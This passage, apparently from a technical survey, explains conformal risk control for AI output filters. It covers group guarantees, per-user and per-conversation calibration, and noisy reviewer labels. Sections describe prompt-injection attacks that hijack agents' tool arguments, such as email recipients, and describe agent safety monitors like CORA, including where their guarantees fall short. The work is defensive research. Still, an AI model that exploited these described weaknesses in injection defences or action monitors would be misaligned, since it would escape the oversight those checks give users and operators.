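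The theorem behind the experiment bounds the remaining bias by an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1) and inversely proportional to the group's share. It assumes that no group indicator is redundant, which is false here because everyone in the data has exactly one of the three races and one of the two sexes. Dropping one indicator solves the problem for ordinary least squares without changing its predictions.

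Being unbiased on average is a weaker guarantee than a controlled error rate. Predictions for women could be right on average while being too high for half of them and too low for the other half. The guarantee also holds for Black people as a group and for women as a group, but not for Black women, whose correction is the sum of the corrections for those two groups.

### Difficulty groups for language-model answers

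*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses groups to decide when a model should answer a multiple-choice question. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then easy, medium and hard questions within each subject. The model answers if its uncertainty score passes the threshold for the most specific group. Otherwise, the system tries the next level up. The method calibrates each level only on the questions that the levels below leave unanswered, and it splits δ equally among the groups.

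One experiment tested three models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, using half for calibration. The target error rate among answered questions was 10%, with δ = 5%, and the test was repeated on 500 random splits.

| Model | Answered: one threshold | Answered: tree | Splits above 10% error: one threshold | Splits above 10% error: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
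| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold failed about twice as often as δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a small sample makes the exact binomial bound more conservative. A likelier reason is that they tested 100 thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, without correcting for the search. Noise in the measured test error would also have caused some apparent failures. The tree uses the same search within each group, so its claimed guarantee has the same problem.

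The tree's guarantee also applies to the answers given at each level, not to all the answers a group receives. A hard question that fails the threshold for hard questions can still pass the top-level threshold, and any error then counts towards the top level's average. The error rate across all hard questions could therefore exceed 10%.

ARC has no subject labels, so difficulty was the only real grouping. Salem and colleagues defined it by the model's own uncertainty score, so "hard" questions are those the model is unsure about. When half the test questions were hard, compared with a third of the calibration questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the target in 47% of splits for Qwen. Defining difficulty by another model's score lowered this to 31%. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these failure rates to 0% and 2%, respectively.

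### Separate risk budgets for tool arguments

AI agents act by calling tools, such as one that sends an email or makes a payment. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Text from such a source may reasonably end up in the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each type of tool argument, called a role, its own threshold and risk budget. Roles include targets (recipients or accounts), credentials, commands and content.

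A detector scores how much untrusted text appears to have influenced each argument, and the system allows arguments with low scores. The loss is 1 if the system allows an argument that an attacker has changed. Targets make up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% limit on the average loss over all arguments would permit an error rate of about 8% for targets. On the InjecAgent benchmark, calibrating all arguments together gave an overall error rate of 2.9%, but the system allowed every attacked target.

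Each model had between 145 and 531 calibration examples for targets, enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 for credentials, which was too few. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. No credential violations got through in their tests, but the certificate covers only the pooled group.

Separate budgets cut the attack success rate across six models from 39.7% to zero, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. They completed 35.1% of tasks without a defence, 25.2% when the system replaced suspicious arguments with trusted values, and 9.9% when it rejected suspicious calls. The system also interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments. Rahman and colleagues estimated all of these figures from recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to recover after a block.

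The budget limits successful attacks as a share of all arguments with that role, so it is easy to meet when attacks are rare. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem. Attacks were common in the benchmarks, where attackers targeted about 85% to 94% of the relevant arguments.

### Groups nobody named

The researchers chose the groups in these experiments, but the available data limited their choices. Rahman and colleagues took most of their roles from an earlier security system. Angelopoulos removed rare groups from the COMPAS data before calibrating, so the guarantee does not cover people in those groups.

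A company may not know a user's age or first language when it decides whether to release an output. If it uses a classifier to guess age, the guarantee covers the people the classifier labels as minors rather than all actual minors. People affected by errors may know which groups matter, but the company has to consult them before it collects labels, because a rare group may need many more examples than a random sample provides.

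Learned features can still fail to distinguish a group with a high error rate. Suppose the detector often misses violations written in a regional dialect. If the features do not distinguish the dialect from standard text, no threshold based on them can treat it differently. The method of Gibbs and colleagues protects a group that nobody named only if the chosen class includes weights that identify the group, and ReCIRC protects it only if the estimated risk curves are accurate for the group's inputs.

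The guarantee is also weaker for combinations of named groups. If a tenth of medical outputs are in Portuguese and a tenth of Portuguese outputs are medical, limiting the error rate to 1% in each group still allows a rate of up to 10% for medical outputs in Portuguese.

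## Guarantees for a user or a whole conversation

People use an assistant repeatedly, so a low error rate per request can still expose many users to an error. Suppose every user sends 200 requests and 1% of all requests lead to a released violation. The share of users who see at least one violation depends on how the violations are distributed across users.

| Where the violations fall | Users who see at least one |
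|---|---|
| All on the same users | 1% |
| Independently across requests | 87% |
| Evenly, two per user | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰. A certificate for the request rate allows all three cases.

### Correlated requests

One user's requests tend to resemble each other because the user returns to the same topics in the same language. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give the example of pupils from several classrooms. Pupils in one class may be more alike than pupils in different classes, so pupils in a pooled sample are not exchangeable with a pupil from a new class. Similarly, swapping one of a user's 27 requests with a request from someone else changes the joint distribution.

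This matters a great deal if the company labels the full histories of a few people, such as the participants in a trial, but little if it has many users and draws 999 outputs at random from all its traffic, since few of those outputs will come from the same user.

Suppose 37 trial users supply 27 outputs each, for a total of 999. At some setting, one user in 20 gets a released violation on 20% of requests and the rest never get one, so the true rate is 1%. The exact binomial test passes a setting if at most four of the 999 outputs are released violations. If the outputs were independent, a setting with a 1% rate would pass about 3% of the time. This one passes about 25% of the time because the 37 users often include only one affected user or none.

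A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per user and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same user. In this example ρ is about 0.19, so the 999 outputs give the company about as much information as 167 independent ones.

### Calibrating over users

The remedy is to treat each user as one example.

1. Choose the unit, such as a user's first 200 requests.
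2. Draw users at random, not requests. A user with 200 requests is 20 times as likely to enter a sample of requests as a user with ten.
3. Give each user one loss. It can be 1 if the user sees any released violation and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of the user's requests that lead to one.
4. Check that the loss is monotone. Tightening the setting can only remove released violations from a recorded history, so both of these losses are monotone, at least if users would have sent the same requests under a stricter filter. The share of a user's *released* answers that break the rules is not monotone.
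5. Run conformal risk control or a high-probability method as before, with n as the number of users.

For the any-violation loss, the only detector score that matters for each user is the lowest among that user's violating outputs. With 999 users and a 1% target, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these scores, as it was for single outputs.

The minimum sample sizes are the same as for single outputs, but they count users instead of outputs, and none of these users may see a released violation at the chosen setting.

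| Target | Guarantee | Users | Labels at 200 requests per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Expectation | 99 | 19,800 |
| 1% | High-probability, δ = 5% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | Expectation | 999 | 199,800 |
| 0.1% | High-probability, δ = 5% | 2,995 | 599,000 |

A 1% target for the any-violation loss is much stricter than a 1% target per request. If requests were independent, the violation rate per request would have to fall to about 0.005%. The share loss is easier to control, but an average share of 1% is compatible with every row of the first table.

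The company could also keep the request as the unit and set a stricter target for each one. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, notes that if each of K steps has an error rate of at most α, the chance of at least one error can be as high as Kα. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most α by limiting each step's error rate to α/K. For 200 requests and a 1% user target, the limit is 0.005% per request. Conformal risk control needs at least 19,999 labeled outputs to meet it, about as many labels as 99 full histories.

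Dividing the target makes it stricter than necessary when errors cluster. If all the violations fell on the same users, a violation rate of 1% per request would have been enough. Calibrating over users takes advantage of any clustering automatically. Li measured the gain on a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Auditing both stages together gave a limit 13.7% tighter than dividing the budget when the audit sample was large enough, but did worse with a smaller sample.

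### Histories of different lengths

The any-violation loss depends heavily on how much someone uses the assistant. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a person who sends ten requests has a 1% chance of seeing one, while a person who sends 2,000 has an 86% chance. A user-level certificate therefore has to state a period, such as the first 30 days. The calibration users must have completed that period, because someone who joined last week may have seen no violations only because they haven't used the assistant for long. The guarantee covers only the stated period. If a 1% limit held separately in each of 12 months, up to 12% of people who stayed for the year could see a violation.

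The share loss does not grow with the length of the history, but it gives every user equal weight. Suppose 900 people send ten requests each and see no violations, while 100 people send 910 each and see violations on 1% of their requests. The average share per user is 0.1%, but the rate over all requests is 0.91%. A company worried about heavy users could calibrate for them as a separate group.

### Conversations and agent runs

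The unit can also be a whole conversation, which may need its own label. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though a filter approves every message. For example, an assistant might give a stalker several harmless-looking facts that together identify someone's home. A loss computed from labels on single messages would not include this harm.

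Reviewers would instead mark the turn where the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. The system would keep a running risk score and end the conversation when the score reached the cut-off. The loss would be 1 if the conversation got to the marked turn. This loss would be monotone because a stricter cut-off never ends a conversation later.

In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) calibrated over whole dialogues. Their system predicts whether a speaker's emotional state is about to change, and it can decline to predict. The loss is a ratio over the predictions it makes, so they made it monotone with the worst-value replacement from Angelopoulos and colleagues. The average loss met the target in all 12 configurations tested, but on the hardest set of dialogues the system made far fewer predictions and missed many more changes.

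*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats an AI agent's complete run as one example. The loss is 1 if any step failed and the system still accepted the run. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, since only complete runs have to be exchangeable. The paper also shows why checking only the final answer is not enough. An answer can look fine even though the agent retrieved the wrong document, so a score based on the answer alone may miss the mistake.

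### What a limit per step says about a task

Many systems still calibrate single steps. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a safeguard for agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, such as a tap or a swipe, given the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. The system executes the action if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted, to guard against prompt injection.

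Feng and colleagues use conformal risk control to calibrate a loss that equals 1 when the system executes a harmful action. They keep all the steps of a task in the same data split so that near-copies of calibration steps don't appear in the test set. But n in their formula still counts steps, so several correlated steps from one task count as separate examples.

They also state that a 1% target keeps harmful actions to 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own, but the loss limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. In one test with 1,075 steps and a 5% target, harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of all steps and about 2.7% of executed actions. In another test with the same threshold, they made up 5.67% of all steps, above the target. That test reported more executed actions, so it may have included some that the Diagnostician let through after the Guardian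 rejected them. The calibrated loss does not cover those actions.

Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 tasks with opportunities for harm, separate from the calibration data, and compared CORA with its base agent, AutoGLM.

| | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps executed | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Harmful executed actions, share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful actions, share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |

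CORA executed many more steps, and a somewhat smaller share of them were harmful, but total harm per step rose. The paper calls the first row "Goal Achievement Rate", although it does not measure whether the agent completed its tasks. Feng and colleagues did measure completion on 20 harmless tasks, and the agent finished eight with CORA and six without it.

The reported running times imply that a task takes about five steps. If every task has exactly five steps and 5% of all steps are harmful, between 5% and 25% of tasks contain a harmful step. The share is 23% if harm occurs independently at each step. For tasks of 20 steps, the range is 5% to 100%.

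Where a real agent falls in that range depends on how its errors cluster. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time. If both need heads, they succeed together half the time, but if one needs heads and the other tails, they never do. Multiplying the two success rates gives a quarter, which is wrong in both cases. In tests on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, errors clustered for both models they tried, and fewer runs failed than would be expected if the steps were independent. These were ordinary mistakes, and harmful actions may cluster differently.

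To limit harm per task directly, Feng and colleagues could count each task as one example, with a loss of 1 if the agent takes any harmful action. At five steps per task, 1,075 steps would come from roughly 200 tasks. That is enough for conformal risk control at a 1% target but too few for the exact binomial bound, which needs 299. The system would also have to stop at the first rejected action. If the agent can continue after a rejection, a stricter threshold might lead it to cause more harm, and the loss would no longer be monotone.

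### The theory of grouped data

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) studied this problem in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. They assume that each subject has a distribution drawn at random from a population of distributions, and that the subject's observations are independent draws from it. Their simplest method picks one observation at random from each subject and discards the rest. The picked observations are exchangeable with one from a new subject, so ordinary conformal prediction applies.

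This can greatly reduce the labelling the company has to do. To control the average share of requests that lead to a released violation, it can label one random request from each of 999 users instead of 200 requests from each of five users. This does not work for the any-violation loss, because the company cannot tell from one request whether the user saw a violation on another.

Lee and colleagues define *hierarchical exchangeability* to mean that the groups are exchangeable with each other and so are the observations within each group. Their method uses all the data, giving each of the K calibration groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its observations. The unseen group gets the remaining 1/(K + 1) and is treated as if it had the worst possible score. For a yes/no loss on each request, this is the same as running conformal risk control over users with the share loss. They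 prove that the error rate for a new group's first observation is at most α and, if the scores have no ties, at least α − 2/(K + 1).

They compared methods in a simulation with a target of covering 80% of new observations, over 500 trials.

| Method | Coverage: 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage: 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits within each group, then across groups | 89.4% | 96.3% |
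| Weight groups equally, with no correction | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| Use one observation per group | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Weight groups equally, with the correction | 85.5% | 81.3% |

The first three methods come from Dunn and colleagues. Using one observation per group came closest to the target in the smaller samples and matched the correct average in the larger ones, but its results varied more from trial to trial.

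For the assistant, calibration can limit the expected share of violations in a new user's history as long as users are exchangeable. Extending that limit to the user's first request also requires the requests within each history to be exchangeable. That assumption is doubtful, because people may start with simple questions and later try to get around the rules.

Repeated observations also help limit the average squared error rate. Lee and Ren limit this rate for neighbourhoods of similar inputs, and Lee and colleagues can limit it across individuals when the data include several independent measurements for each one. The company could get a similar guarantee by setting each user's loss to the share of request pairs in which both requests lead to a released violation. If a user's requests are independent given the user, a 1% target in Lee and Ren's sense means a limit of 0.01% on this loss,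 the square of 1%. Conformal risk control would need at least 9,999 users to certify that limit.

### New users and known users

Dunn and colleagues distinguish predicting for a new subject from predicting again for a subject already in the data. The guarantee for a new user requires no history from that user, because it is calibrated on other users' data and assumes only that the new user is a random draw from the same population. For a known user, the company can calibrate on that person's own requests if they are exchangeable over time, but a 1% target requires at least 99 labelled requests from that person.

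Many users fall in between, with a few labelled requests. The company cannot simply add these requests to the pooled data, as Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026). The known user has a fixed number of observations so far, while the other users' totals may arise in a different way, so the groups are no longer exchangeable. The paper's method randomly picks another user with a longer history and removes that user from the calibration data. It then treats the known user's history as being as long as the removed user's, with most of it still unseen. The method uses half of the known user's observations to adapt the prediction to that person and adds the other half to the calibration data.

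The proof assumes that the length of a user's history is unrelated to the user's behaviour. This assumption could easily be false for an assistant if the people who send the most requests are also the ones who test its limits.

The guarantee from Mallick and colleagues is still an average over the people who might have been the known user, and the guarantees for new users are averages too. If a company with a million users certifies that at most 1% of them will see a released violation this month, 10,000 people could see one, and they could be the same 10,000 every month. The certificate does not limit any particular person's chance to 1%. Calibrating on that person's history comes closer to an individual guarantee, but it still averages over their requests and over calibration draws. No useful distribution-free guarantee covers the exact message they send next.

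## Wrong and disputed labels in the calibration set

The loss on an output depends on what a reviewer recorded, so the guarantees described so far limit the rate of *recorded* violations. A company that certifies a 1% rate certifies that at most 1% of outputs would be both released by the system and marked as violations by its reviewers. This holds however careless the reviewers are, as long as the same labelling process would apply to future outputs. But the rate of true violations, which are what users see, can be higher or lower.

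### From recorded violations to true ones

Let p be the true rate of released violations and r the share of outputs that the system releases, both out of all outputs. Suppose reviewers miss a share m of the released violations and wrongly flag a share f of the released acceptable outputs. Then

recorded rate = (1 − m)p + f(r − p)

Missed violations make the certified error rate too low. With m = 30% and f = 0, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.43%. At a million outputs a day, that is about 4,300 more released violations a day than at a true rate of 1%. If the company is confident that m is at most 30%, it can calibrate to a recorded rate of 0.7% instead. Conformal risk control then allows six recorded violations among the 999 outputs instead of nine, and the exact binomial bound allows two instead of four.

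False flags make the filter withhold too many acceptable outputs. With f = 2%, even a perfect filter that releases no true violations has a recorded rate of 2% times the fraction of outputs it releases, so it can meet a 1% target only by withholding half of all outputs. Reviewers wrongly flag about 19 of the roughly 950 acceptable outputs in the calibration set, and most of these have low detector scores because nothing is wrong with them. These low scores fill the bottom of the sorted list of "violations" and lower the cut-off. Under the exact bound, the company would release only about a quarter of its outputs.

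Because violations are rare, a low false-flag rate can outweigh a much higher miss rate. If the true violation rate is 1% and the system releases 90% of outputs, a 0.34% false-flag rate cancels a 30% miss rate.

The true rate of released violations depends on the share of them that reviewers missed, which may be much higher than the reviewers' overall miss rate. Suppose 3% of outputs are blatant violations and 2% are subtle ones. Reviewers catch all the blatant ones and miss three quarters of the subtle ones, so they miss 30% of violations overall. If the detector also gives subtle violations lower scores than blatant ones, calibrating to a recorded rate of 1% releases all the subtle violations, which add 0.5 percentage points to the recorded rate, and then enough blatant ones to add the other 0.5. The true rate is 2.5%, because reviewers missed 60% of the released violations. Correcting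 the recorded rate with the overall miss rate would give only 1.43%.

To estimate m, the company can have experts recheck released outputs that reviewers marked as acceptable. This takes a lot of work. In the first example, with 90% of outputs released, experts would have to recheck 2,000 of them to find about ten missed violations.

### When noisy labels make calibration stricter

In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) work out when calibrating on wrong labels still protects against errors on the true ones. Conformal prediction gives each example a score, which is high when the label looks wrong for the input. Their main theorem is that the prediction sets contain the true label at least as often as promised if the noise makes scores larger, meaning that the recorded label's score is at least as likely as the true label's to exceed any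 given value. For the release filter, this condition requires the recorded rate to be at least as high as the true rate at every setting, or f(r − p) ≥ mp.

Random mistakes usually satisfy this condition. Suppose a share ε of the labels are each replaced by a label drawn at random from K classes, and the prediction sets always include the most likely labels. Then the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + ε(K − 1)/K. Einbinder and colleagues also tested real mistakes on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, which differed from the majority vote about 5% of the time. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

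No such result can hold for every kind of noise. The paper proves that whenever noise changes the distribution of labels, some score function produces sets that are less likely to contain the true label than sets calibrated on clean labels. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, random flips raised an ideal classifier's coverage from 90% to about 94%, but relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered it. Einbinder and colleagues note that this pattern is not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may record a rare abnormality as normal. A reviewer who overlooks a violation makes the same kind of mistake.

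The preprint *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022) argued that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. In the more cautious published version, robustness depends on the noise being "dispersive", meaning that it spreads the labels out.

The published version also covers conformal risk control. For a system that lists the objects in a picture, it proves that the share of true labels missed stays within the target if the following conditions hold:

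- each label is recorded wrongly less than half the time
- the list includes the most likely labels
- the picture fully determines the true labels
- the number of recorded labels for a given picture never varies.

The last condition excludes annotators who sometimes leave out a label without adding another. For image segmentation, the main result assumes that the true pixel labels are independent given the image, which is unrealistic for objects such as polyps. An appendix relaxes this assumption. For numerical predictions, it is enough that the noise has mean zero and the loss is convex in the true value.

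In most of the experiments, calibrating on noisy labels kept the true risk within the target even where these conditions failed. In one, volunteers labelled 117 MS COCO photographs and missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image. A threshold calibrated on 105 of those images kept the share of missed labels within the target on 40,000 cleanly labelled ones. In another, 40% of the labels were wrong and the true risk still met every target. The exception was a numerical task with simulated data, designed to violate the paper's assumptions. The noise averaged zero but the loss was not convex, and the true risk exceeded the target. None of the paper's risk-control experiments used annotators who miss labels but never add wrong ones.

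### Correcting for known noise

If the company knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula:

p = (recorded rate − f·r) / (1 − m − f)

With m = 30%, f = 2% and r = 90%, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a recorded rate of 2.48%, so the company could calibrate to 2.48% and release far more. This is risky because the result depends heavily on f. If the real false-flag rate were 1%, a recorded rate of 2.48% would mean a true rate of 2.3%. Lowering the target to allow for misses is safer than raising it to allow for false flags, since overestimating m only makes the company withhold some acceptable outputs.

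Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, correct prediction sets separately for each true label. They define the *coverage inflation factor* for label k as

Δₖ(t) = Fₖ(t) − F̃ₖ(t)

where Fₖ(t) is the share of examples truly labelled k whose score for that label is at most t, and F̃ₖ(t) is the same share among examples recorded as k. Ordinary calibration on the recorded labels covers the true label k with probability at least 1 − α plus the average of Δₖ at the chosen threshold. The factor can be positive or negative, so noise can make the sets too cautious or too permissive.

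The filter's miss rate is the share of violations it releases. If reviewers overlook violations at random and never flag acceptable outputs, the violations they record are a random sample of all violations, so the inflation factor for the miss rate is zero and the only effect is a smaller sample. The same mistakes would have raised the true rate over all outputs by 43%.

False flags also cause problems for the miss rate. If 5% of outputs are violations, m = 30% and f = 2%, about 35% of the recorded violations are really acceptable outputs. To bring the recorded miss rate down to 10%, the filter must withhold at least 70% of these mislabeled outputs, and therefore roughly 70% of all acceptable outputs.

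To remove this waste, Sesia and colleagues assume that the recorded label depends only on the true label. The scores of recorded violations are then a mixture of scores from true violations and from acceptable outputs, in proportions that follow from the noise rates. Their method uses this mixture to estimate the inflation factor and adjust the threshold. On the same photographs with about 50 labels each, it gave smaller sets than ordinary calibration while keeping the 90% coverage. The assumption fails if reviewers miss subtle violations more often than blatant ones.

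*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a simpler correction for uniform noise, where a known share ε of labels has been replaced at random. Coverage of the recorded labels is 1 − ε times coverage of the true labels, plus ε times coverage of a random label. Coverage of a random label is the average set size divided by the number of classes, so it can be computed without labels. With ten classes, ε = 20% and an average of 1.5 labels per set, the threshold that covers 90% of true labels covers only 75% of recorded ones. The method therefore searches for the threshold that covers 75% of recorded labels.

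An organisation knows the noise rate exactly when it randomises labels itself, for instance to protect privacy. Otherwise it has to estimate the rate, and the guarantee depends on that estimate. Einbinder and colleagues also mention a correction that works for any noise of bounded size, but it requires lowering α by roughly the probability that a label is wrong. With a 1% target, 1% of wrong labels would use up the whole target. (The preprint prints the correction with a plus sign, which would loosen the target.)

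### Tests with randomly flipped labels

Three papers from 2026 flipped calibration labels at random and measured the error rate on clean test data.

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, filter false claims out of a model's descriptions of images. Each claim's score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The loss is the share of kept claims that are false, or zero if none are kept. They calibrated on 400 images, flipped labels at random, and averaged the results over 20 sets of flips. With 15% of labels flipped, the average loss fell from 0.054 to below 0.001, but the share of responses with no claims left rose from 25% to 77%.

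*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates a language model that judges which of two answers people would prefer. The model is given each pair in both orders and abstains when its averaged preference is close to even. The target is a 10% error rate among the judgments it gives. The paper tests four judge models on three benchmarks, with 1,000 calibration pairs and 500 random splits.

Salem and colleagues ran the third test on science questions, with the same 10% target. They present it as a test of their tree of difficulty groups, but it probably used a single threshold, because the results without noise are identical to those they report for a single threshold.

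The table gives the true error measure and the share of cases the system answered. The *SCOPE* results are for the Llama-70B judge on RewardBench, a collection of human preferences.

| Labels flipped | IntroConformal: error | Answered | SCOPE: error | Answered | Science questions: error | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 75.0% | 9.8% | 93.3% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 46.5% | 5.4% | 64.6% | 2.8% | 56.6% |
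| 10% | 0.1% | 32.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| 15% | Under 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

These results follow almost entirely from arithmetic. Take 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, and flip 5% of the labels. About 47 correct answers now count as errors, while only two or three errors now count as correct. In general, if the true error rate among answers is e and the flip rate is ε, the recorded rate is

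e + ε(1 − 2e)

The recorded error rate is higher than the true rate e whenever fewer than half the answers are wrong. If the recorded rate is 10% and 5% of labels are flipped, the true rate has to be 5.6%, and the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark in *SCOPE* had true rates of 4.6% to 5.6%. With 10% of labels flipped, the true rate would have to be zero, and with more than that, no threshold can pass except by luck. *IntroConformal* still returns answers with 15% flipped because a response with no claims left counts as zero loss, so the filter can lower the average loss from false errors by removing every claim from more responses.

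A stricter target leaves much less room for label noise. If the target is 1% and the system releases 90% of its outputs, flipping one label in 100 would use up nearly all of the allowed error.

Salem and colleagues consider the extra abstention valuable when label quality is uncertain, because the system fails visibly instead of giving wrong answers. This holds for random label flips, but reviewers who overlook errors only change labels from wrong to correct, which lowers the recorded error rate. If they marked 30% of the judge's errors as correct and made no other mistakes, a recorded error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 14.3%, and the system would answer more often than it should. None of the three papers tested this, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias could make the threshold too permissive.

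### When reviewers disagree

Some labels are disputed because the rule is unclear or the case is borderline. In these cases, there may be no true label for the company to recover. Suppose five reviewers label every output. The system releases some outputs that two of the five call violations, and these make up 2% of all outputs. All five reviewers agree that everything else it releases is acceptable.

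| How the company combines the labels | Rate of released violations |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% |
| Share of reviewers who object | 0.8% |
| Any reviewer objects | 2% |

A majority vote discards disagreement among experts, so Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, instead turn the experts' opinions into a probability for each possible label, known as a soft label. Their guarantee then applies to the labels that experts would give the next example if the same rule combined their opinions. They consider this the best possible guarantee, since no one observes labels from the true distribution.

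For the filter, the company can use soft labels directly. It sets the loss on a released output to the share of reviewers who object, and the loss on a withheld output to zero. This loss is monotone and never exceeds 1, so conformal risk control applies unchanged. In the running example, the losses on released outputs may total at most nine, which allows nine unanimous violations or 45 outputs to which one reviewer in five objects. The guarantee limits the chance that the system releases the next output and a randomly chosen reviewer objects to it.

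Stutz and colleagues instead draw labels at random from each example's label probabilities. With one draw per example, the method is ordinary conformal prediction and, as *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) explains, keeps the usual 1 − α guarantee. Several draws make the result depend less on which labels happen to be drawn, but their proof then guarantees only 1 − 2α, because the general rule it uses for averaging p-values doubles the error bound. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 1 − α guarantee by using e-values. Conformal risk control also guarantees 1 − α here if the loss on each example is the total probability of the labels missing from its prediction set.

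*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes a related method that predicts the split of opinion itself. The method returns a region of possible splits that contains the actual split with probability at least 1 − α.

Averaging reviewers' labels makes sense when their disagreement is mostly noise, but less sense when they are applying different rules. If some reviewers take "no medical advice" to mean no diagnoses, and others think it also rules out repeating the dose printed on a packet, the average of their labels describes neither policy.

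The company can instead write down both readings, have reviewers label every output under each, and publish a certificate for each. It might set a target of 1% for the narrow reading and 3% for the broad one. With 999 outputs, conformal risk control then allows up to nine released violations under the narrow reading and 29 under the broad one. The company deploys the stricter of the two resulting thresholds, which keeps both guarantees. Customers who care about the broad reading can see that its limit is 3%, not 1%.

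### Labels from a model

Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *IntroConformal* uses labels from GPT-5.4 for two of its three tasks. One person checked 372 of these labels and agreed with 86%. The 14% disagreement rate is larger than the 10% error level used for testing each threshold, and readers can't tell whether the true error rate is higher or lower than the recorded one without knowing which way the disagreements went.

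Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a model's labels without trusting them. The model labels a large sample, people label a small one, and the small sample measures how far off the model is. At each setting, the estimated risk is

(average loss on the large sample, by model labels) + (average of human loss − model loss on the small sample)

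The second term corrects the first, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. But it is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone only if the model usually agrees with people.

Another version, for yes/no losses, uses exact binomial bounds. It replaces the correction with the rate at which people find errors the model missed, and ignores errors that only the model reported. Leaving those out can only make the result more cautious.

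With a 1% target and δ = 5%, the company could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the detector, the judge model and the judge's instructions.
2. Draw 100,999 outputs at random from the same traffic. People label 999 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge labels all of them.
3. Start at the fallback and loosen the setting step by step. At each step, count the released outputs among the other 100,000 that the judge calls violations, and calculate an upper bound on their rate with a failure probability of 0.5%.
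4. Among the 999, count the released outputs that people call violations and the judge calls acceptable. Calculate an upper bound on this rate with a failure probability of 4.5%.
5. Add the two bounds, stop when the total reaches 1%, and deploy the last setting that passed.

Suppose that at some setting the judge flags 400 released outputs among the 100,000. The first bound is about 0.45%. If people find one released violation that the judge missed, the second bound is 0.49%, so the total is 0.94% and the setting passes. If they find two, the total is 1.10% and the setting fails.

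The judge raises the chance of certifying a good setting. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge catches four fifths of the released violations with no false flags, this setting passes about 74% of the time, compared with about 44% using the 999 human labels alone.

The judge does not reduce the minimum number of human labels, because human labels are still needed to show that it rarely misses violations. Even if the judge found almost no released violations, the company would need about 309 human labels with no misses, slightly more than the 299 it needs without a judge. With the judge's bound at 0.45%, the company would need about 570.

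The judge's false flags also count in full. If the judge wrongly flagged another 0.5% of the outputs that the system releases, this setting could not pass. The general version subtracts false flags, but its bounds are wider in small samples. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano found that the general version does better than the yes/no version only with a few thousand human labels.

They also tested calibration without a correction. On ImageNet, they filled in missing labels with a classifier's top guess, which was right about 81% of the time, and used the same classifier to build the prediction sets. Calibrating on these labels as if they were real failed to control the error rate, because the classifier always scores its top guess at least as high as the true label. A company would have a similar problem if its judge accepted the same violations that its detector misses, since only the human-labeled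 sample would reveal them.

The correction makes the certificate match the human labels, including their mistakes. If the people checking the 999 outputs overlook the same subtle violations as the judge, the second count stays at zero and the company certifies a setting that is too loose.

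## Reusing calibration data

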